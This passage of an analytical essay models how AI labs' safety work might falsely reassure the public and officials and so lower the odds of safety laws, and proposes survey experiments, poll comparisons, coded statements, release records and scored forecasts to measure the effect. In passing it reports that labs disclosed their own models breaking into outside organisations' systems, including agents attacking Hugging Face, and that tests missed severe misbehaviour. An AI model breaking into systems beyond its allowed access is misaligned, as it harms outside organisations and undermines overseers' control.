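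Lobbying and safety work could also strengthen each other if lobbyists use the safety work as evidence. If together they made the law 16 points less likely, safety work's share would be the average of 3 and 6, or 4.5 points. So an estimator should first estimate the total fall in the law's chances and then divide it among the causes.

The same problem arises with acceleration, the harm a lab does by speeding up the technology. Part of that harm may come from releases that its managers approved sooner because they trusted a new safeguard. Estimators can enter these earlier releases more easily as a share of B than as a protective action with its own d and v. The one-developer model's central guess was that developers offset 40% of a safety gain by taking more risk. If all 20 basis points of B come from making the lab's own models safer, the deduction is 8 basis points, about nine times the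 modest case's deduction for the lost law. It would reduce the modest case's net benefit from 20.6 to 12.6. But an estimator who has already counted the earlier releases under acceleration should not subtract the 8 again.

Two other overlaps are easy to miss. If the estimate of d comes from an experiment that measured people's overall reaction to labs' publications, including the frightening parts, d already includes the alarm, and crediting it separately would count it twice. And if labs' safety work prevented two laws that would have protected against the same danger, the combined loss is less than the sum of the laws' separate values. Suppose the risk is 2,500 basis points and each law would remove 44% of the remaining risk. The first law removes 1,100, and the second removes 44% of the remaining 1,400, or about 620.

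### Reporting a range

The deduction is better estimated as a range than as a single figure, which would not show how little anyone knows about the inputs. The estimator can give each input a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and then combine the ranges. Multiplying all the lowest values together, and then all the highest, would overstate the uncertainty, because the inputs are unlikely all to be extreme at once.

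This example uses ranges of 0.1 to 0.6 for s, 0.5 to 10 points for d, and 10 to 1,100 basis points for v. If the three inputs are independent and each has a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the deduction has a median of about 0.6 basis points and a 90% range of 0.03 to 11. The chance that it exceeds a B of 20 is about 2%. Multiplying the three lowest values gives 0.005 basis points, and multiplying the three highest gives 66.

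The average deduction is 2.8 basis points, nearly five times the median, because a few very large values pull it up. An estimate of the lab's expected effect should subtract the average. Subtracting the median would take away only 3% of the lab's credit, when the expected loss is 14%.

In this calculation, v accounts for about 64% of the variance of the logarithm of the deduction, d for 26% and s for 9%. Better evidence about what a law would achieve would therefore narrow the estimate more than another survey of how people feel about AI companies. If policy experts agreed that the relevant law was worth between 50 and 200 basis points, the chance of a deduction above 20 would fall below one in a thousand.

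If instead the relevant law was strict and worth between 300 and 2,400 basis points, the average deduction would be about 10 basis points, half of the direct benefit. The chance that safety work did net harm would be about 12%, before any alarm credit. An estimator should report the result for each law separately, because averaging them would hide that the disagreement is mostly about what the law would have done.

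The inputs are not independent. Stricter laws have a larger v but usually less chance of passing, which limits d and makes extreme deductions rarer. People who think AI is very dangerous will give high values to both B and v, so combining one person's B with another person's v can produce a negative net effect that neither of them believes. Anyone combining published figures should check that B and v are based on the same overall probability of catastrophe and the same view of whether safety research works.

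## Observations that would show whether the effect is large

The values of d and s used so far come mostly from judgement and from experiments about pollution and packaging. Researchers could get better values from evidence about AI by running a survey experiment, comparing polls from before and after a lab's assurances failed, coding officials' statements, recording what developers release, and scoring officials' forecasts. A test is useful only if a large effect and a small one would produce different results, so an estimator should write down the results expected from each before looking at the data.

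### A survey experiment with three groups

A survey company would randomly assign people to three groups. One would read nothing about AI labs, another would read an accurate one-page summary of a lab's safety framework, and the third would read the same summary plus the framework's known limits, for example that the company can rewrite the policy, that it dropped its general pledge to pause, and that its tests missed severe misbehaviour. Everyone would then rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that a developer's model will break into an outside organisation's systems within a year, and how strongly they support a law that requires independent approval before a lab releases its most powerful models.

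A panel of experts who have read the underlying documents also answers the first question, and its median is the benchmark for how much confidence is warranted. Suppose people who read nothing put the chance of a break-in at 40%, the panel puts it at 25%, and people who read the summary put it at 18%. The summary lowered perceived risk by 22 points, of which 15 were warranted and 7 were false assurance. If the summary's readers had said 32%, none of the reassurance would be false, because they would still be more worried than the experts.

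If the effect is large, the summary should lower perceived risk below the panel's figure and cut support for the law by about the 10 points that Malhotra and colleagues found, and the added limits should restore most of that support. If the effect is small, support should differ between the groups by at most a point or two, even if perceived risk changes.

The number of people needed in each group is

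n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the difference the researchers want to detect and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their average. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. With σ = 30, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 565 people in each group, or 1,700 in all. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 3,500 in each group, or 10,600 in all, because the required number is inversely proportional to δ².

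Real surveys need more people than this, because weighting the answers to represent the whole population makes the estimates less precise. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of 1,330 American adults, had a design effect of 1.68, so it needed 1.68 times as many people as a simple random sample for the same precision. The same design effect would raise 565 to about 950. Asking everyone about the law a few weeks before the experiment reduces the number needed. When the centre asked the same people the same AI questions about four months apart, their answers had correlations of 0.55 to 0.66. With a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the earlier answers cuts the required number by 36%.

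Several things could hide an effect or imitate one. People who read nothing may already assume that a large company has safeguards, as they apparently did in the experiment on machine suffering. In that case the summary would add little, because they are already thoroughly reassured. The group that reads about the limits helps detect this. If that group supports the law much more than the people who read nothing, then either existing assurance was keeping support down or the limits were alarming in themselves.

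Support may also be too high to rise much. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of American adults already backed independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Only 53% backed it strongly, so a scale that records strength of support leaves more room for an increase than a yes-or-no question does.

Answers also depend heavily on the alternative a question offers. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight framings. A ban on local data centres drew 57% support when the alternative was data centres without AI-specific rules, but only 38% when the alternative included guardrails. A one-page summary is unlikely to have an effect as large as that 19-point gap, so all three groups must see identical questions. The institute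 also asked voters to choose between required and voluntary government review, and 65% chose required review while 22% chose voluntary. That question would suit the experiment well, because reassured people should shift towards the voluntary option.

Existing surveys can't replace the random assignment. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* found that people with more trust in AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions, but some people may trust the companies because they dislike regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 79% of people who expected AI's effect on the country to be somewhat negative thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 57% of those who expected equally good and bad effects. Even if these expectations caused the whole difference, a lab's publications would have to move one person in ten from the first group to the second to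 lower the share who think the government has done too little by about 2 points.

Officials are much harder to recruit. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. With about 500 officials divided into three groups, researchers could detect a difference of about 9 points or more, which is barely enough to find an effect as large as the one Malhotra and colleagues found among officials. The officials surveyed sat on county, city and township bodies, and 57% thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years. State legislators would be better subjects, but there are fewer of them.

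### Polls before and after an assurance failed

An *event study* compares a measurement from shortly before a date with one from shortly after it. Anthropic's new policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed an assurance when no accident had happened. Between July and September, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their models, and Anthropic withdrew much of its first account. Concern about AI and support for rules should have jumped after these events if the public had been relying on the assurances, and stayed roughly the same if few people had been.

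The comparison works only when the wording stays the same, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare. In May 2026, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In October the figure was 64% in an AP-NORC poll (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Different pollsters ran the two surveys, so the drop doesn't show that the summer's break-ins calmed people down. The answer options also matter. In one survey discussed in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), 37% of people chose a middle answer when the pollster offered it.

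A few pollsters did repeat a question. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked about concern and excitement most years since 2021, most recently in a survey of 3,488 adults. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July, 1,241 of whom had also taken part in its February–March survey. Reuters and Ipsos polled 4,446 adults in August 2025 (The Daily Star, *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*) and 4,506 over six days ending on 5 October 2026 (CNA, *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*). They also repeat a question about AI's effect on society in smaller polls, most recently one reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Gallup (2026) asks every year whether AI does more harm than good.

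| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 50%, June 2025 | 52%, June 2026 | Anthropic dropped its pledge |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 65%, February–March 2026 | 68%, June–July 2026 | The news of the dropped pledge had time to spread |
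| AI could get out of control and risk humanity's future, voters (CNA) | Roughly the same as the later answer, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 | The dropped pledge and the break-in disclosures |
| Government should not use AI to choose military targets, voters (CNA) | 49%, August 2025 | 57%, October 2026 | The dropped pledge and the break-in disclosures |
| AI is having a negative effect on society (The Straits Times) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | Anthropic withdrew much of its July account |
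| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31%, 2025 | 39%, 2026 | A year of AI news |

Public opinion didn't clearly change after the pledge was dropped. Pew's 2-point rise is within the margin of error for two surveys of that size, and Annenberg's 2.5-point rise has a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.1 to a rise of 7.2. Annenberg's surveys can detect a real change, since opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose by 12 points over the same four months. But interviews for the earlier survey ran from 17 February, a week before the new policy took effect, to 20 March, so it doesn't cleanly measure opinion beforehand. The most likely reason for the lack of a clear change is that few Americans had heard of the pledge. It can't have reassured voters who didn't know about it, although it may have reassured specialists and officials.

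The break-ins are a stronger test because they were widely reported. An alarming incident should raise concern even among people whom no lab had reassured, so no change in concern is stronger evidence against a large effect than a rise would be for one. The share of voters who feared that AI could get out of control hardly changed, although the same pollster found an 8-point rise on military targets. This is the best polling evidence that the effect on the public is small.

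The comparison between the polls still has weaknesses. Concern could have risen in the summer and fallen back within the 14 months between them. OpenAI paused training in September, and the White House Accord came days before the October poll ended, so new assurances may have replaced the ones that failed. The poll question is also about danger, not support for a law.

Other polls show signs of a rise. The 3-point increase from August to September was within the margin of error, but it took the negative share to its highest level since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a clearer increase in a poll conducted from 18 to 21 September. By then an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over the risk of extinction, and 69% of Americans had followed the news that AI companies were calling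 for a slowdown, so the break-ins were one of several possible causes. Gallup's 8-point rise covers a whole year and brought the figure almost back to its 2023 level of 40%.

Concern was also growing for reasons unrelated to safety work. In December 2025, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, and from 61% to 73% among adults under 30, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). A good event study would therefore include a question about jobs as a control. News of a break-in should make people more afraid of losing control of AI without changing their expectations about jobs, so if both worries grew, that would suggest another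 cause.

Annenberg could improve the evidence cheaply by questioning the same people again. Its last interviews took place before OpenAI said that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the June and July answers would show what people thought before that news. The centre could also ask whether each person had heard of labs' safety work before the summer. If false assurance was large, the people who had heard of it should have changed their minds most.

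In a November 2025 poll by the campaign group Demand Progress, 12% of likely voters trusted AI companies to prioritise safety adequately and 70% did not (*National AI Toplines*, 2025). Repeating the question would show whether that trust has gone. The low starting figure already suggests that the break-ins had little trust to destroy.

Local officials' opinions can change quickly. Hatz and colleagues asked them the same questions before and after the release of ChatGPT, and support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%. The researchers can't rule out other influences in that year, and the release of a new product isn't the failure of an assurance. But a third survey would show whether the events of 2026 raised support by a similar amount. If they didn't, false assurance had probably not been suppressing much support for a law.

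### What officials say while a decision is open

Hearings, veto messages and consultation replies (comments that a government invites on a draft rule) are direct evidence about officials. An estimator can sort them with the three codes already described: reason to act, reason to wait and model. If reassurance is preventing or weakening laws, officials who had backed a measure should start citing labs' safety work as a reason to wait while the vote is still open, and strict provisions should disappear from the next draft. If it isn't, the citations should come mainly from people who had always opposed the measure, or should treat the labs' frameworks as a model to copy.

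The main difficulty is telling whether a lab's pledge was a legislator's reason or only an excuse, and the failures of 2026 offer a way to do this. Suppose a legislator said in 2025 that a limit on releases was unnecessary because Anthropic had promised to pause. After February 2026 that reason no longer held. If the legislator then became more supportive of a limit, the pledge had probably influenced the earlier position. If the legislator found a new reason to oppose it, the pledge was probably an excuse, and the deduction for that vote is close to zero.

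Replies to government consultations can be used to separate the effect of reassurance from that of lobbying. If a lab asks a government to drop an audit requirement because its own framework already covers the subject, it is using its safety work to lobby, and the loss should be attributed to both causes. A government that drops the requirement after replies that never mention safety work was probably responding to something other than that work.

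A search that finds no cases still limits how common they could be. If none of 60 statements by officials who have yet to decide cites a lab's safety work as a reason to wait, the true share is probably below 5%. With no cases in n independent observations, the upper end of the 95% confidence range is about 3/n. These statements cover only the reasons officials give in public, but lobbying records and interviews with staff could fill part of the gap.

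### Releases that follow a new safeguard

To study the developers' own risk-taking, a researcher can list model launches and record when the company introduced a new safeguard, whether its framework would have prevented the release without that safeguard, whether a rival had just launched something comparable, and whether the launch documents cite the safeguard as a reason for the release or only list it.

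If labs respond strongly to safeguards (a low η), releases should cluster soon after new safeguards, and labs should release models they had been holding back once the safeguards are ready. If they respond weakly, release dates should follow rivals' launches and the supply of computing power, regardless of safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos, a model able to find and exploit flaws in widely used software, to a vetted group of partners working on defence. If the company gives similar models to more people, a researcher can check whether it did so after a new safeguard, a competitor's launch, or both.

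A release that follows a new safeguard is weak evidence that the safeguard caused it, because companies often build safeguards for releases they have already scheduled. Launch documents that mention safeguards are weak evidence too, because California's law requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and companies routinely mention their safeguards there. Internal records of what managers planned before the safeguard existed would settle the question, but outsiders could see them only through an auditor, a court or a former employee.

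Researchers can also use the record to estimate m, which measures how far a developer overrates an improvement. They compare the effectiveness the developer claimed at launch with what independent testers found later. Suppose a lab believes that a classifier removes 99% of the risk per unit of activity, when it really removes 95%. In the one-developer model with η = 5, the lab becomes about 2.5 times as active, whereas a correct belief would have made it 1.8 times as active. Total risk falls to 12.6% of its old level, compared with 9.1% with the correct belief, so the mistake loses only a small part of the classifier's benefit.

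Net harm requires a much larger mistake. If a safeguard actually halves the risk, total risk rises above its old level only if the lab believes the safeguard removes more than about 97% of the risk. With η = 2, believing that it removes more than 75% is enough. If testers regularly found errors this large, that would justify a deduction greater than the direct benefit, regardless of what happened to any law.

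### Officials' forecasts, scored against events

A researcher could also ask officials for the probability of each of these events in the next 12 months: a developer reports that a model broke into an outside system, a company loosens a written safety commitment, and an outside tester defeats a safeguard within a week of its launch. At the end of the year, the researcher would compare the forecasts with what happened.

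If officials are falsely reassured, the events should happen more often than they forecast. Suppose they give each of ten events a 10% chance and three happen. That suggests overconfidence, but even if every forecast was right and the events were independent, three or more would happen about 7% of the time. For nine or more events out of 30, that probability would be about 0.2%. Real incidents are often linked, as when one partner's faulty test environments caused three of Anthropic's break-ins, so a researcher needs forecasts of more events than this calculation suggests, spread over several companies and kinds of failure.

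Overconfidence alone doesn't show that labs caused it. In the survey by Hatz and colleagues, 52% of local officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and people who know little can underestimate a danger without having read any system card. So the researcher should give a random half of the officials the summary of a lab's framework before they forecast. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. If the summary lowers officials' forecasts and improves their scores, the reassurance was warranted. If it lowers the forecasts but worsens the scores, the researcher has measured false assurance directly, without an expert panel.

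Labs that hide incidents weaken this test by making complacent forecasters look accurate. Undetected incidents have the same effect. Anthropic did not find its January break-in until months later, so anyone who had forecast a low risk for the year would have seemed right in the meantime. The test also covers events far smaller than a catastrophe, and an official who judges ordinary incidents well may still judge extreme ones badly.

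### From results to the deduction

A survey measures support, so the estimator still has to convert its result into a change in a law's chance of passing. Suppose the summary of one lab's framework lowers support by 5 percentage points among the people who read it. In the Verasight survey, 56% of adults said they were not familiar enough with the situation to say whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety. If only the other 44% have absorbed anything about labs' safety work, support falls by 2.2 points across all adults. At the higher of the two guessed conversion rates, half a percentage point of probability for each point of support, the law becomes 1.1 points less likely to pass. This figure is already s × d because the summary described a single lab, so multiplying it by s again would make the deduction too small. The deduction is about 1 basis point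 for a law worth 100 basis points and 12 for a law worth 1,100.

If the direct benefit is 20 basis points, the strict law's deduction cancels it when readers' support falls by about 8 points, which the survey with 565 people in each group would easily detect. For the weaker law, worth 100 basis points, support would have to fall by about 90 points, which is unrealistic. Showing that the deduction is close to zero can be much harder. The deduction is below 1 basis point only if support falls by less than about 4.5 points for the weaker law, or less than 0.4 points for the strict one. Detecting a 0.4-point fall would take more than 80,000 people in each group.

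Nearly all officials may know that the frameworks exist. Among officials, a fall of 3.6 points would cancel the benefit for the strict law at the same conversion rate. To detect a fall of that size, a survey would need about 1,070 officials in each group, or 3,200 in all, which is roughly six times as many as Hatz and colleagues reached in either year.

| Test | Input it informs | Result that puts the deduction near zero | Result that puts it above the direct benefit | When it can start |
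|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey experiment | s × d for one lab, or d if the summary covers all labs | Support falls by less than 4 points, for a law worth 100 basis points | Support falls by 8 points among the public or 4 among officials, for a law worth 1,100 | Now |
| Polls before and after | d | Support for rules hardly moves after a failure that most people heard about | Support rises by 12 points or more, mostly among people who knew of the safety work, for a law worth 1,100 | Now for existing polls, later for new rounds |
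| Coded statements | d among officials, and s where they name a lab | Only long-standing opponents cite safety work as a reason to wait | A deciding official who backed a strict provision drops it and cites a lab's work | Now |
| Release records | η and m | Launch dates don't depend on safeguards | The lab believes a safeguard removes 97% of the risk when it removes half, with η = 5 | Now for public documents |
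| Scored forecasts | The share of d due to false assurance | Officials' forecasts match events or are too gloomy | No result alone, since forecasts don't show how officials vote | Now, with results after a year |

A near-zero result applies only to the audience and law tested. The October poll supports choosing a low d for voters but gives almost no information about a committee chair.

The largest source of uncertainty in the deduction is v, the risk that the law would have removed, and none of the tests helps to estimate it. Narrowing that uncertainty requires evidence about what laws achieve, for example whether a compulsory audit finds dangers that the company had missed.

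The tests also can't detect the loss of a law that nobody proposed. A survey can measure support for a licensing bill, but not whether a sponsor would have come forward. Legislators' staff may remember ideas they abandoned, but they may misremember why. An estimator can only enter a guess for this loss and label it as one. Suppose that without the labs' safety work, the chance of someone proposing a strict law would have been 5 percentage points higher, and the law would have had a 20% chance of passing once proposed. Then d is 1 percentage point, and with s = 0.3 and v = 1,100 the deduction is 3.3 basis points, which none of the five tests would detect.
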